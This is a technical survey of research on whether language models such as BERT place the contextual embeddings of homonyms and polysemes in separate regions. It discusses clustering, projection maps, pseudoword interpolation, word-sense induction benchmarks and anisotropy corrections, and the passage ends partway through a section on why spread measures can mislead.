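# Word senses in the representation space of language models: do homonyms and polysemes occupy separate regions?

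## Homonyms, polysemes and the vectors that language models give to words

A word sense is one of a word's meanings. "Bank" can mean a firm that looks after money or the edge of a river, and "chicken" can mean a bird or its meat. Language models are programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. They represent a word as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Since about 2018, the leading models have computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word. A researcher can therefore collect hundreds of sentences that contain "bank", take the model's vector for the word in each one, and check whether the vectors for the two senses lie in different parts of the space.

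### Unrelated meanings and related senses

In homonymy, one word form has unrelated meanings. Haber and Poesio (2024) illustrate this in *Polysemy* with the match that leaves a burn mark on the carpet and the match that goes into overtime. The psychologist Rodd (2026) writes in *Word Meaning* that such meanings share a form by historical accident, and gives the example of a dog's bark and a tree's bark.

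In polysemy, one word has several related senses. "School" means the building in "the school has an ugly facade", the administration in "the school banned a type of shoe", and the team in "the school won the tournament". These senses arise by metonymy, in which a word for one thing comes to be used for something associated with it. Other senses arise by metaphor, such as the "mouth" of a river.

Polysemy is regular if a word's two senses differ in exactly the same way as two senses of at least one other word, a definition that Haber and Poesio take from the linguist Apresjan. "Chicken" qualifies because "lamb" and "rabbit" also name both an animal and its meat. In other patterns, "bottle" can mean the container or its contents, and "book" the paper object or the text. The survey reports that Srinivasan and Rabagliati (2015) found evidence of 27 such patterns in 14 other languages.

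Homonymy is much rarer than polysemy. Trott and Bergen (2023) report in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* that about 7% of English words are homonymous and 84% are polysemous. Haber and Poesio cite an estimate of 4% for homonymy and an estimate that 40% of frequent words are polysemous, but they also cite scholars who hold that practically every content word is polysemous. Estimates of polysemy depend heavily on what counts as a separate sense.

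Haber and Poesio also object to calling a word a homonym or a polyseme. The firm and river's-edge senses of "bank" are homonymous, but the firm and building senses are polysemous, so the terms properly describe pairs of interpretations. Most experiments still sort whole words, because the older psychological literature provides lists of whole words.

The border between homonyms and polysemes is disputed because each of the usual tests fails in some cases. One test is etymology, under which two meanings are polysemous if they come from the same word. By that test "flour" and "flower" belong together, though hardly any speakers today sense the connection. Trott and Bergen recount that both come from one French word, which meant a blossom and also the choicest part of something, and that English spelled them alike until the 18th century. Even "bank", the textbook homonym, is doubtful if traced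 back far enough. Its money sense comes from the Italian *banco*, a moneylender's bench, which Italian had taken from a Germanic word related to the river sense. Nobody has a principled answer for how far back to go.

The other test is whether people feel the meanings to be related. This is closer to what a psychologist wants to know, but the feeling varies between people, can be influenced by invented etymologies and comes in degrees. "Port", for example, can mean a harbour or a harbour town, which are closely related, but also a wine, which seems unrelated to either. (The wine is named after Porto, a city named for its harbour.) Psychologists call words like this, with features of both homonyms and polysemes, hybrids.

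The border between polysemy and ordinary variation in context is also disputed. A boy and a cheetah run differently, but few people would say that "run" has a separate sense for each. Dictionaries disagree about how finely to divide a word into senses. Several linguists have concluded that the uses of a word lie on a single gradient, from identical in meaning through related to completely unrelated. Any test of a language model that relies on the labels "homonym" and "polyseme" therefore depends on the judgement of whoever assigned them, and someone else might have labelled the borderline words differently.

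### How a model turns a sentence into vectors

Before 2018 the standard approach gave each word form a single vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known such method, word2vec, in two versions. One version averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it to predict the missing word. The other uses a word to predict its neighbours. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are surprisingly regular. For example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen".

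The vectors stay fixed after training, and "bank" has only one, whose position reflects both money sentences and river sentences. This single vector keeps some trace of the ambiguity. In *Probing Lexical Ambiguity*, Beekhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared 964 unambiguous English words with 4,096 polysemes and 355 homonyms. Some of the word representations they tested, but not all, differed detectably between the three groups. But a word with one vector cannot occupy two regions, so we cannot directly ask whether its senses lie apart.

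The question of separate regions does arise for transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and the GPT models. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model looks up a stored vector for each token and adds a vector for the token's position in the text. BERT also adds a vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two passages. At this point "bank" still has the same stored vector in every sentence.

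The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" takes in information from "river" in the first layer and again in the second, when the vector for "river" already includes information from its own surroundings. Every layer outputs a new vector for every token. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger one has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a passage of ten tokens yields 120 vectors in the smaller model. The vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word in one text, at a given layer, is called a contextual embedding. Anyone reporting where "bank" lies in a model therefore has to specify the layer.

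A model's vocabulary may contain only parts of a rare word. If a word is split into k tokens with vectors h1 to hk at some layer, researchers commonly use their average, (h1 + … + hk) / k, as the word's vector, though some use the vector of the first or last token instead. Common ambiguous words such as "bank" and "bark" are usually single tokens, which is one reason they appear so often in this literature.

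The information in a model's vectors depends on the task it was trained on. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, chiefly to predict hidden words. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaces 80% of those with a special mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token in all three cases. In "she deposited the cheque at the ___ on her way home", the words both before and after the gap help to fill it. Models that use the context on both sides are called bidirectional.

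GPT and most later large language models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict the next token and each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. Without this restriction, the model could see the token it is supposed to predict. An autoregressive model therefore gives "bat" the same vector at every layer in "The bat slept in the attic" and "The bat broke at the handle", because it has read only "The bat" when it computes that vector. In "A nocturnal bat" and "A wooden bat", the clue comes first, so the vectors can differ. A study that feeds the same sentences to an autoregressive model and one that reads in both directions may find worse separation between senses in the autoregressive model simply because many clues come after the word.

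The usual measure of closeness between two vectors, for word2vec and transformers alike, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), where u · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers and |u| and |v| are their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity. A transformer's vectors tend to point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy, so two unrelated words can score well above 0, and a similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores are typical for the model.

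### WordNet and SemCor

Testing whether a word's vectors group by sense requires knowing the sense of each occurrence. For English, researchers have mostly relied on two resources from Princeton University. One is WordNet, a lexical database that a computer can search (Miller, 1995). Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept. For example, "board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee". Links between synsets record, for instance, that a maple is a kind of tree. In 1995 the database held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses. A fixed list of each word's senses, like WordNet's, is called a sense inventory.

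WordNet does not distinguish homonymy from polysemy, as Miller applies the word "polysemous" to any word with more than one sense. In the early 1990s, its entry for the noun "horse" had five senses: the animal, a chess piece, a piece of gymnastic equipment, a carpenter's frame and heroin. The chess piece is obviously named after the animal, while the connection with heroin is unclear, but the entry does not mark this difference. Studies that compare related and unrelated WordNet senses therefore need another source to identify which senses are related.

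SemCor is a body of text in which people have marked each word's WordNet sense. It began in 1993, when Miller, Leacock and colleagues, in *A Semantic Concordance*, set out to label the Brown Corpus, a million words of American writing from newspapers, novels, essays and technical prose. An annotator went through the text word by word and chose the right sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb from the WordNet senses shown on the screen. The finished corpus covers 352 texts and, according to NLP-progress' *Word Sense Disambiguation*, contains 226,036 sense labels. It became the most widely used training material for word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which listed sense a word has in a given sentence.

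The labels have weaknesses that affect every study built on them. Because the annotators worked through running text, common senses have many examples and rare ones few or none. Bentivogli and Pianta estimated in 2005 that about 2.5% of the labels are wrong. The annotators used an old version of WordNet, 1.6, and according to Sketch Engine's *SemCor*, the labels were converted to version 3.0 automatically.

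### The prediction

The idea that meanings occupy places in a space is older than BERT and comes partly from psychology. Rodd (2020), in *Settling Into Semantic Space*, describes a person's knowledge of word meanings as a high-dimensional space in which each familiar meaning is a stable state. Context helps a reader who meets an ambiguous word settle into one of these states. On this theory, as Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shades of meaning*, a word is homonymous to the extent that its meanings are far apart and do not overlap, and polysemous to the extent that its senses are close together and overlap. The difference is one of degree, and no set distance divides polysemes from homonyms. The theory can therefore accommodate "port", which has two meanings close together and one far away.

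Evidence from reading speed supports the theory. In a 2002 experiment by Rodd and colleagues, people recognised homonyms more slowly than unambiguous words, and polysemes faster. Two years later the same group reproduced both effects in a small neural network. Unrelated meanings slowed the network because it began in a blend of them and had to settle on one, while overlapping senses formed a broad basin that was easy to settle into. But the researchers had built the distances and overlaps into the network. Cevoli and colleagues give this as their reason for studying language models, where nobody sets the arrangement by hand. If the same arrangement appears there, the statistics of text are enough to produce it.

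That would still leave open whether people acquire it in the same way, or have it at all. The prediction also has to be restated before it can be tested. In Rodd's theory a familiar meaning is a single point, but a language model produces a point for every occurrence of a word, so a meaning becomes a cloud of points. Clouds can be far apart, touch or overlap, and there is no longer one obvious way to measure "near and overlapping".

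### Three meanings of "separate regions"

When researchers say that a model keeps senses in separate regions, they can mean three different things, and the studies test different ones.

"Separate regions" can mean that the vectors form distinct clusters with hardly any occurrences between them. One can look for such clusters without sense labels, by drawing a map of the vectors or running a clustering algorithm, and then check whether the clusters match the senses. They may match something else, such as topic or grammatical role.

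A weaker claim is that occurrences of one sense lie closer to each other, on average, than to occurrences of another. Testing it requires sense labels and a measure of distance, usually cosine. The claim can hold even if the two senses' regions partly overlap.

Finally, researchers can mean that a classifier can find a boundary between the senses. They train a simple classifier on some labelled vectors and test it on vectors left out of training. The test needs unseen vectors because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can split almost any 769 points in any way, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the senses occupy separate regions.

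When a word's senses form compact clusters with wide gaps between them, an occurrence's nearest neighbour normally has the same sense and a flat boundary can normally separate the senses. The reverse does not hold, as an idealised example shows. Suppose that each of two senses forms a round cloud in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the centres of the clouds lie 4 units apart. The squared distance between two occurrences of the same sense is then 2 × 768 = 1,536 on average. For occurrences of different senses it is 1,536 + 16 = 1,552, about 1% more. Squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, so an occurrence's nearest neighbour will often have the other sense. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the centres puts about 98% of the occurrences on the correct side. A study of these clouds could therefore correctly report almost no separation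 if it compared distances, and almost complete separation if it trained a classifier.

Cevoli and colleagues applied all three readings to the same material, 500 passages with the homonym "bark" and 500 with the polyseme "shade", using the last layer of the larger BERT. They labelled each passage's sense by the Italian word Google Translate chose for it, which after some merging gave two senses of "bark" and fourteen of "shade". On a two-dimensional map, "bark" formed two groups with few links between them, while the groups of "shade" overlapped. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 within a sense of "bark" and 0.49 between its senses; for "shade" the figures were 0.55 and 0.51. A classifier trained on half the passages correctly labelled 94% of the remaining "bark" passages and 74% of the "shade" ones. When the team replaced the Italian labels with the judgements of three British readers,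 these rates rose to 98% and 84%.

The ordering fits Rodd's prediction on every measure. But two words are a small sample, and the comparison is not quite fair to "shade", because choosing among fourteen labels is harder than choosing between two, however the vectors are arranged. The 74% is still far above the 7% expected from random guessing among fourteen equally common labels, though the proper baseline is higher because the labels are not equally common. A researcher looking for gaps would therefore conclude that the senses of "shade" share a region, even though a classifier trained on the same vectors would suggest that BERT's vectors largely distinguish them.

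## Maps and clusters of a word's occurrences

### Drawing a map of one word

The most direct way to look for separate regions is to plot a word's contextual embeddings, taken at one layer from several hundred sentences. A projection method reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and the researcher reads the sentences in each visible group to find out what they have in common.

The simplest projection, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which the points vary most and plots the points along the first two. Distant points can overlap in the plot, but close points stay close. The best-known plots of word senses use UMAP, a relative of the older method t-SNE. Both try to keep each point near its nearest neighbours, which distorts larger distances.

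t-SNE starts from the probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour, p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σi²) / Σk exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σi²), where d is the distance in the original space and the sum runs over all points other than i. The width σi is larger where points are sparse and smaller where they are crowded, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, the "perplexity". The method then computes similar probabilities for positions on the page and moves the points around until the two sets agree as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, gives closer neighbours stronger links, and lays out the resulting network on the page.

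### The map of "die"

The best-known map of this kind comes from *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), which later papers cite as either Coenen et al. or Reif et al. Its application lets a user enter a word and pick a layer. It retrieves 1,000 sentences containing the word from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, runs them through the smaller BERT model, and plots the word's vectors from that layer with UMAP.

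For "die", the plot showed three well-separated groups, one for each of three meanings. Within one group, the points were also roughly ordered by how many people die in the sentence. No dictionary has separate senses of "die" for one death and for many, so BERT's vectors apparently reflect finer differences than dictionary senses do. The paper adds two maps of "lie" and reports that different senses are typically separated on such plots, but it does not count how many words show this.

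"Die" is also an easy case because the verb for ceasing to live and the noun for a gaming cube differ in grammar as well as in meaning, and either difference could separate them on the map. Coenen and colleagues called the map exploratory and went on to test the vectors with a classifier, which is covered below with the other trained classifiers. Cevoli and colleagues likewise measured distances in addition to mapping "bark" and "shade".

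### False gaps and torn groups

Coenen and Pearce, who helped produce the "die" map, warn in *Understanding UMAP* that the size of a cluster on a UMAP plot means nothing, that the distance between two clusters is likely to be meaningless, and that random noise can look clustered if the user sets the number of neighbours low. They advise drawing several plots with different settings.

Some gaps on these maps do not exist in the data. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) traced them to jumps in the projection. When a point moves smoothly from the middle of one group to the middle of another in the original space, its place on the map can jump from one cluster to the other. Points from the zone where two groups overlap therefore end up inside one of the two clusters. This happened with 500 points drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped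 clouds, and low perplexity also broke the clouds into many small fragments. Photographs that were ambiguous to an image classifier likewise landed in well-separated clusters. A sentence in which "school" means partly the building and partly the administration could also be placed inside one cluster, and the map would not show that its vector lay halfway between the two.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that one cannot infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the original data are clustered. Their argument uses the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the formula above multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σi²), which cancels. The probabilities therefore do not change, and neither does the set of maps that t-SNE can produce.

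In an example with numbers close to those of the earlier two round clouds, any two occurrences of the same sense have a squared distance of 16, and any two of different senses have a squared distance of 32. Adding 1,520 to both gives 1,536 and 1,552, which differ by about 1%. The set of maps t-SNE can produce is the same for both datasets, but the silhouette score, a common measure of clustering, falls from 0.29 to 0.005. For each point, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its own group and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. It is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that hardly differ.

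The order of each point's neighbours is the same in both datasets, so a t-SNE plot can still show which points are closer to which. Earlier mathematical work had also shown that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data produce separate clusters on the map. However, clusters on the map may not exist in the data, and the map may also miss clusters that do. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of data with two real clusters, the clusters vanished from the plot.

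Their proof covers t-SNE, not UMAP, but UMAP can split a single group in two. In an example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), UMAP drew one class of points as two pieces with another class between them, while a second run with the same default settings drew the class whole. A researcher who saw only a plot like the first might wrongly conclude that a word has two senses.

If a researcher maps fifty words and prints only the clearest map, readers learn that one word's occurrences look separated but not how the other forty-nine words looked. Labelling the clusters after seeing the plot is also weak evidence, because almost any group of sentences has something in common. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores separation on the full vectors and uses the flat plot only as an illustration.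 To prevent both problems, it requires users to choose the words and categories beforehand. For "current", the categories might be Wikipedia articles on physics, economics and physical geography. A broad "geography" category would include economic geography, and so mix the ocean sense with the banking one.

### Regions without gaps

Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, measured what earlier work had mostly shown in pictures. They took up to 500 vectors per word from BERT's last layer, with WordNet senses from SemCor as labels, and tested whether a flat boundary can divide the senses and whether the vectors form clusters that an algorithm can find without labels.

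For the first question, the team reduced the vectors with PCA before training a linear classifier, because a flat boundary can split almost anything in 768 dimensions. The published accuracies are averages over "was", "one" and "is", with the two most common senses of each. On vectors left out of training, the classifier was right 74% of the time with 10 dimensions, which kept 30% of the variance, 80% with 20 dimensions and 89% with 100. Guessing would give about 50%, since the team balanced the two senses. The words are odd choices for a study of meaning, but the team picked them because SemCor has enough examples. They report similar results for other words.

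The team tried five clustering algorithms that determine the number of clusters automatically, on words such as "bank", "key", "run" and "arms". With default settings, none of them found distinct clusters, and the vectors formed one continuous mass. The researchers then spent 300 trials per algorithm searching for settings that would produce clusters matching the WordNet senses. They scored each match with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of occurrences belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

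The best algorithm scored 0.457, and the other four scored between 0.170 and 0.316. These are the highest scores from the search for settings, so they probably overstate how well the algorithms perform. Yenicelik and colleagues required a score of at least 0.7 to call an overlap significant.

The best algorithm split the occurrences of "arms" into four clusters. One held the weapons sense, as in "arms race", and the other three all concerned limbs. The paper attributes the differences among those three to sentiment, with handcuffed arms labelled frightened, an embrace loving, and the third group confident. The last label seems strained, since the sample sentence for that group is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle. Topic would explain the split just as well. Either way, the algorithm separated the homonym's two meanings and then divided the limb sense in ways that dictionaries do not.

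The paper concludes that BERT has regions for different senses but that these regions blend into one another. The evidence fits this conclusion, though the paper notes that a low score against WordNet can mean either that the vectors have no clear clusters or that their clusters don't match WordNet's fine distinctions. The result with default settings supports the first explanation, at least for the last layer of one model and about a dozen words.

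### Walking between two senses

Real sentences supply only scattered points, so a map of them cannot show what, if anything, lies between them. In *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explored the space between them by making artificial word vectors, called pseudowords, and using BERT's predictions to determine how the model interpreted each one.

Take "The event is in London". The word under study is "in", and "London" is the cue that gives away its sense, place rather than time. The procedure has two steps:

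1. Run the sentence through BERT and record the contextual embedding x of "in". Then keep BERT fixed and search for an input vector z that, when it replaces the stored vector of "in", makes BERT output something as close as possible to x. Formally, z minimises |BERT(z) − x|².
2. Hide "London", feed in z in place of "in", and look at the words that BERT predicts for the gap.

BERT's first five guesses were "progress", "June", "July", "April" and "September" with the ordinary stored vector, and "London", "Dublin", "Edinburgh", "Paris" and "Sydney" with the pseudoword. Across 94 short sentences covering eight ambiguous verbs and prepositions, the top guess fitted the original sense 77.6% of the time with pseudowords and 39.8% without. With pseudowords, the hidden word itself was the top guess in only 24.5% of cases, so they did not simply encode that word.

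Next the team moved away from each pseudoword in random directions. At cosine distances of up to 0.4, the model's top guess fitted the sense in 74.9% of cases. Between 0.6 and 1 the share fell to 36.3%, and beyond 1 to 14.1%. For "The event is in Canada", small moves produced the names of other countries, while larger ones produced adjectives such as "annual" and "amateur", which don't fit the gap. The team calls places where this happens "sense voids".

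They also took points on the straight line between two pseudowords for different senses, z1 and z2, by computing (1 − α)z1 + αz2 for α from 0 to 1. Between "in London" and "in August", BERT's guesses at α = 0.4 were four cities and "June", and at α = 0.8 they were all months. Between "on the plate" and "on Wednesday", its guesses for "The dinner is on the ___" at α = 0.4 included "same", "usual" and "winner". Averaged over 40 pairs of sentences, one sense gave way to the other gradually, but some individual pairs had a sharp border, some had a stretch where both senses mixed, and some had a void where the guesses fit neither sense.

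This is better evidence for regions than any plot, because it covers points that no sentence produced. But the walks went through BERT's input vectors, whereas maps and clustering algorithms use its output vectors, so the findings of voids and of seamless transitions do not contradict each other. BERT also received only 30,000 different word vectors as input during training, so a void may be a spot where the model was never trained to produce sensible output. Karidi and colleagues reply that people routinely treat BERT as a function on a continuous space. That is true, but the voids could still result from the limited training inputs.

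Another limit is that pseudowords transfer poorly to other sentences. When the pseudoword for "for" in "The book is for reading" was moved to "The cup is for ___", the model usually still predicted "reading" or something incoherent. Averaging the pseudowords of several sentences did worse than plain BERT, with 11.1% of top guesses correct against 31.5%. Training one pseudoword on 14 sentences together raised the figure to 57.4%. On this evidence, a sense is not a single input vector that can be moved from sentence to sentence. The study also tested only verbs and prepositions, in short sentences that the researchers wrote for it, and the senses were mostly related to each other, so it provides little evidence about homonyms like "bark".

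### Word-sense induction

If a word's senses form natural clusters, a program should be able to recover them from unlabelled text. This task is called word-sense induction. The program sorts all occurrences of a word into groups without being given the number of senses or their meanings. Researchers then compare the groups with the senses that human annotators assigned.

B-cubed F, a widely used score for comparing clusters with senses, can favor a grouping that misses a rare sense over one that isolates it. An occurrence's precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and its recall is the share of all occurrences with that sense that are in its group. The score averages each over all occurrences and combines the average precision P and average recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Consider a word with nine occurrences of a common sense and one of a rare sense. Putting all ten in one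 group gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.90. Isolating the rare sense but splitting the common one into groups of five and four gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, for a score of 0.71.

Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that earlier tests understated how well it works to leave all of a word's occurrences in one cluster. The standard datasets, from the SemEval competitions of 2010 and 2013, consist of hand-picked ambiguous words. The first has 100 words with 3.8 senses on average, and the second has 50 words. Ordinary text contains many words with only one sense, and a program that processes a whole corpus must first identify which words are ambiguous. Mosolova and colleagues therefore drew nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from SemCor, keeping every word that occurred at least twice.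 Their development set has 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 words, with 1.9 senses per word on average, and the test set is about the same size.

The researchers compared several approaches with two trivial baselines. PolyLM, the best earlier system, learns a fixed number of sense vectors for each word while training to predict hidden words. Another system clusters the substitutes that BERT proposes for each occurrence. They also gave large language models the numbered sentences and asked for a sense label for each. The table shows B-cubed F and normalised mutual information (NMI), both in per cent on the development set.

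| Method | B-cubed F | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| All occurrences in one group | 73.6 | 28.1 |
| PolyLM (large) | 73.0 | 33.6 |
| Clusters of BERT's substitutes | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 19.4 |
| Each occurrence in its own group | 24.1 | 20.7 |

No program scored higher on B-cubed F than putting all of a word's occurrences in a single group. On NMI, PolyLM came first, 5.5 points ahead of the single group. Mosolova and colleagues prefer B-cubed F because NMI does not penalise a program for splitting one sense into several pure groups, as the algorithm of Yenicelik and colleagues did with "arms". The finding that no program beats the single group therefore depends on the choice of measure.

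Clustering the contextual embeddings directly, which is the closest test of the claim about regions, did no better. The team tried every layer of two sizes of BERT. One algorithm, which repeatedly merges the closest groups and uses the silhouette score to decide where to stop, scored 71.1 with the larger BERT. The single-group baseline scored higher on nouns and adjectives. On verbs, which have the most senses, it scored 65.7, against 65.8 for the larger BERT and 67.8 for a version trained further on example sentences from Wiktionary.

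Adding 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks raised the larger BERT's score to 73.6, level with the baseline, but on the test set it scored 74.0 against the baseline's 74.4. Only methods that used information from Wiktionary beat the baseline. The best of these scored 76.0 on the test set. It used the dictionary to train the embeddings, to force example sentences of the same sense into one group, and to set the number of groups, so it did not discover the senses from the vectors alone.

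The poor results of the language models are weaker evidence. The models date from 2024, the smaller ones lost track of the task after about 300 sentences, and each had to sort all of a word's sentences at once. In 2026 Yoshikawa and Sasaki, in *LLMによって生成した語義定義文を用いた単語語義のクラスタリング*, had a language model write definitions of the senses and used them to reassign occurrences to groups. Their method beat earlier induction methods on the SemEval datasets and recovered more of the rare senses. However, those datasets are hand-picked, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

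Another objection to SemCor is that its labels follow WordNet's fine distinctions. The CoNLL competition *Robust Word Sense Induction* (2025) tried to avoid any fixed inventory of senses by having many annotators each sort the occurrences of a word such as "band" into senses of their own making. The score counts pairs of occurrences on which the annotators agree and discounts contested pairs, so a program loses little for disagreeing where people also disagree. The competition again used only about 25 chosen words per language.

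These results are evidence against the strongest claim about separate regions, that a word's senses form clusters that can be found without knowing the senses in advance. On ordinary text, an algorithm cannot reliably distinguish a word with two senses from a word with one sense that occurs in varied contexts. The results are much weaker evidence about homonyms, which are so rare that "bank" and "bark" could form clean clusters without changing the average much.

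## Distances within and between senses

Uses of a word in different senses can be farther apart on average than uses in the same sense, even if no clustering algorithm finds a border between the senses. Researchers test this weaker claim by comparing average distances, with or without sense labels.

### Three averages

Suppose a word occurs n times in a collection of texts, and a model gives these occurrences the vectors x1 to xn at some layer. The word's spread is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

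spread = Σ [1 − cos(xi, xj)] / (n² − n), summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

Many papers give the average cosine similarity instead and call it self-similarity, which is one minus the spread. Neither figure requires sense labels.

With labels, a researcher can split the pairs into two sets. Within-sense similarity, W, is the average cosine over pairs that have the same sense. Between-sense similarity, B, is the average over pairs that have different senses. If q is the share of all pairs that have the same sense, then

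spread = q(1 − W) + (1 − q)(1 − B)

A word can have a large spread because its senses lie far apart, because the uses of each sense vary a lot, or because few pairs of its uses share a sense.

### Correcting for anisotropy

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated words are in the same layer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. In GPT-2, random pairs of words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, the occurrences of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 are less alike than unrelated words are on average.

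Ethayarajh corrects self-similarity by subtracting a baseline, the average cosine similarity of randomly drawn word occurrences in the same layer. After this correction, self-similarity still fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, so the vectors became more dependent on context.

The words with the lowest self-similarity included "the", "of" and "to". Ethayarajh inferred that the variety of a word's contexts, rather than the number of its senses, drives the variation in its vectors. The inference is better supported for "the" than for "of" or "to", because prepositions arguably have several senses, which is why Karidi and colleagues chose them as test cases. Still, the vectors of a word with a single sense can evidently vary widely.

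Subtracting a baseline shifts every similarity in a layer by the same amount, so it does not change which pairs are closest or the gap between W and B. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine, and subtracting a baseline does not correct for this. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the first dimension their similarity is 0.

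In the smaller BERT, Timkey and van Schijndel found a baseline of 0.51 in layer 11 and 0.37 in layer 12, the last. One of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the baseline in layer 11 and 69% in layer 12. When they recomputed the similarities without that dimension, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones in layer 11 and about 21% in layer 12. Most of the variation in cosine similarity in those layers therefore came from that one dimension. Such "rogue" dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, and in GPT-2 they had little influence on the model's predictions.

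Standardisation worked best as a remedy. It subtracts each dimension's average over a large text sample and divides by the standard deviation, so that every dimension counts about equally. With five rogue dimensions removed, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including layers of GPT-2 where Ethayarajh had found almost no difference.

Newer models have the same problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report a baseline of 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. In the layer they examined most closely, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports baselines above 0.90 for several Qwen models and still applies the 2019 correction, subtracting the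 baselines before comparing similarities.

The baseline is also disputed as a measure of anisotropy. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that it depends on where the data is centred. Subtracting the average vector from every vector lowers the baseline to about 0, however unevenly the vectors fill the space, so a low baseline does not prove that a few dimensions have stopped dominating. The disambiguation score, covered below in the comparison across models, is a later attempt at a measure for word senses that accounts for anisotropy.

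### The spread of 641 words

Cevoli and colleagues made the largest comparison of spread between homonyms and polysemes in their first study, before they examined "bark" and "shade". They took 641 words from two published word-recognition experiments, already sorted into 259 homonyms, 140 polysemes and 242 unambiguous words. They collected 2.59 million passages containing these words, each about 100 words long, from the British National Corpus and ran them through the larger BERT model. They then computed each word's spread from its last-layer vectors, without using sense labels.

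As expected, ambiguous words spread more than unambiguous ones. For the words from one experiment, the beta (a standardised regression coefficient, larger for stronger effects) was 0.27 for homonyms and 0.46 for polysemes, each compared with unambiguous words. A different analysis of the words from the other experiment gave the same two values, 0.27 for the number of unrelated meanings and 0.46 for the number of related senses. In a further set of 128 words from that experiment, the number of senses accounted for 39% of the variation in spread and the number of meanings for 4%.

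The order of the two effects is surprising because, under Rodd's theory, one would expect homonyms to spread more. Cevoli and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems inconsistent with the theory. They suggest that polysemes vary greatly in how closely their senses are related, and that lexicographers decide subjectively whether a use is a new sense or a new meaning. They advise against strong conclusions. They also compared homonyms and polysemes only with unambiguous words, not directly with each other.

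Independent evidence supports their first point. Raters in *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* judged the senses of some polysemes to be much closer than those of others, and the paper concludes that polysemes do not form a single category. But this variation does not by itself explain why polysemes should have a larger average spread.

A different measure reverses the order. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports how widely a word's 20 nearest neighbours in word2vec are scattered. The scatter was 0.28 for homonyms and 0.24 for polysemes in one setting, and 0.32 and 0.30 in the other. Homonyms had the higher scatter in both, as the theory predicts, but the measure concerns the neighbours of a fixed vector rather than a word's own occurrences.

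### Why spread can mislead

The occurrences of a polyseme can be more spread out than those of a homonym even though its senses are less separate. As a small example, suppose four occurrences of each word lie on a line, two for each sense, with ordinary distance in place of cosine distance.

| | Sense A | Sense B | Spread | Average distance within a sense | Average distance between senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
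| Homonym | 0 and 1 | 5 and 6 | 3.67 | 1 | 5 |
| Polyseme | 0 and 6 | 3 and 9 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

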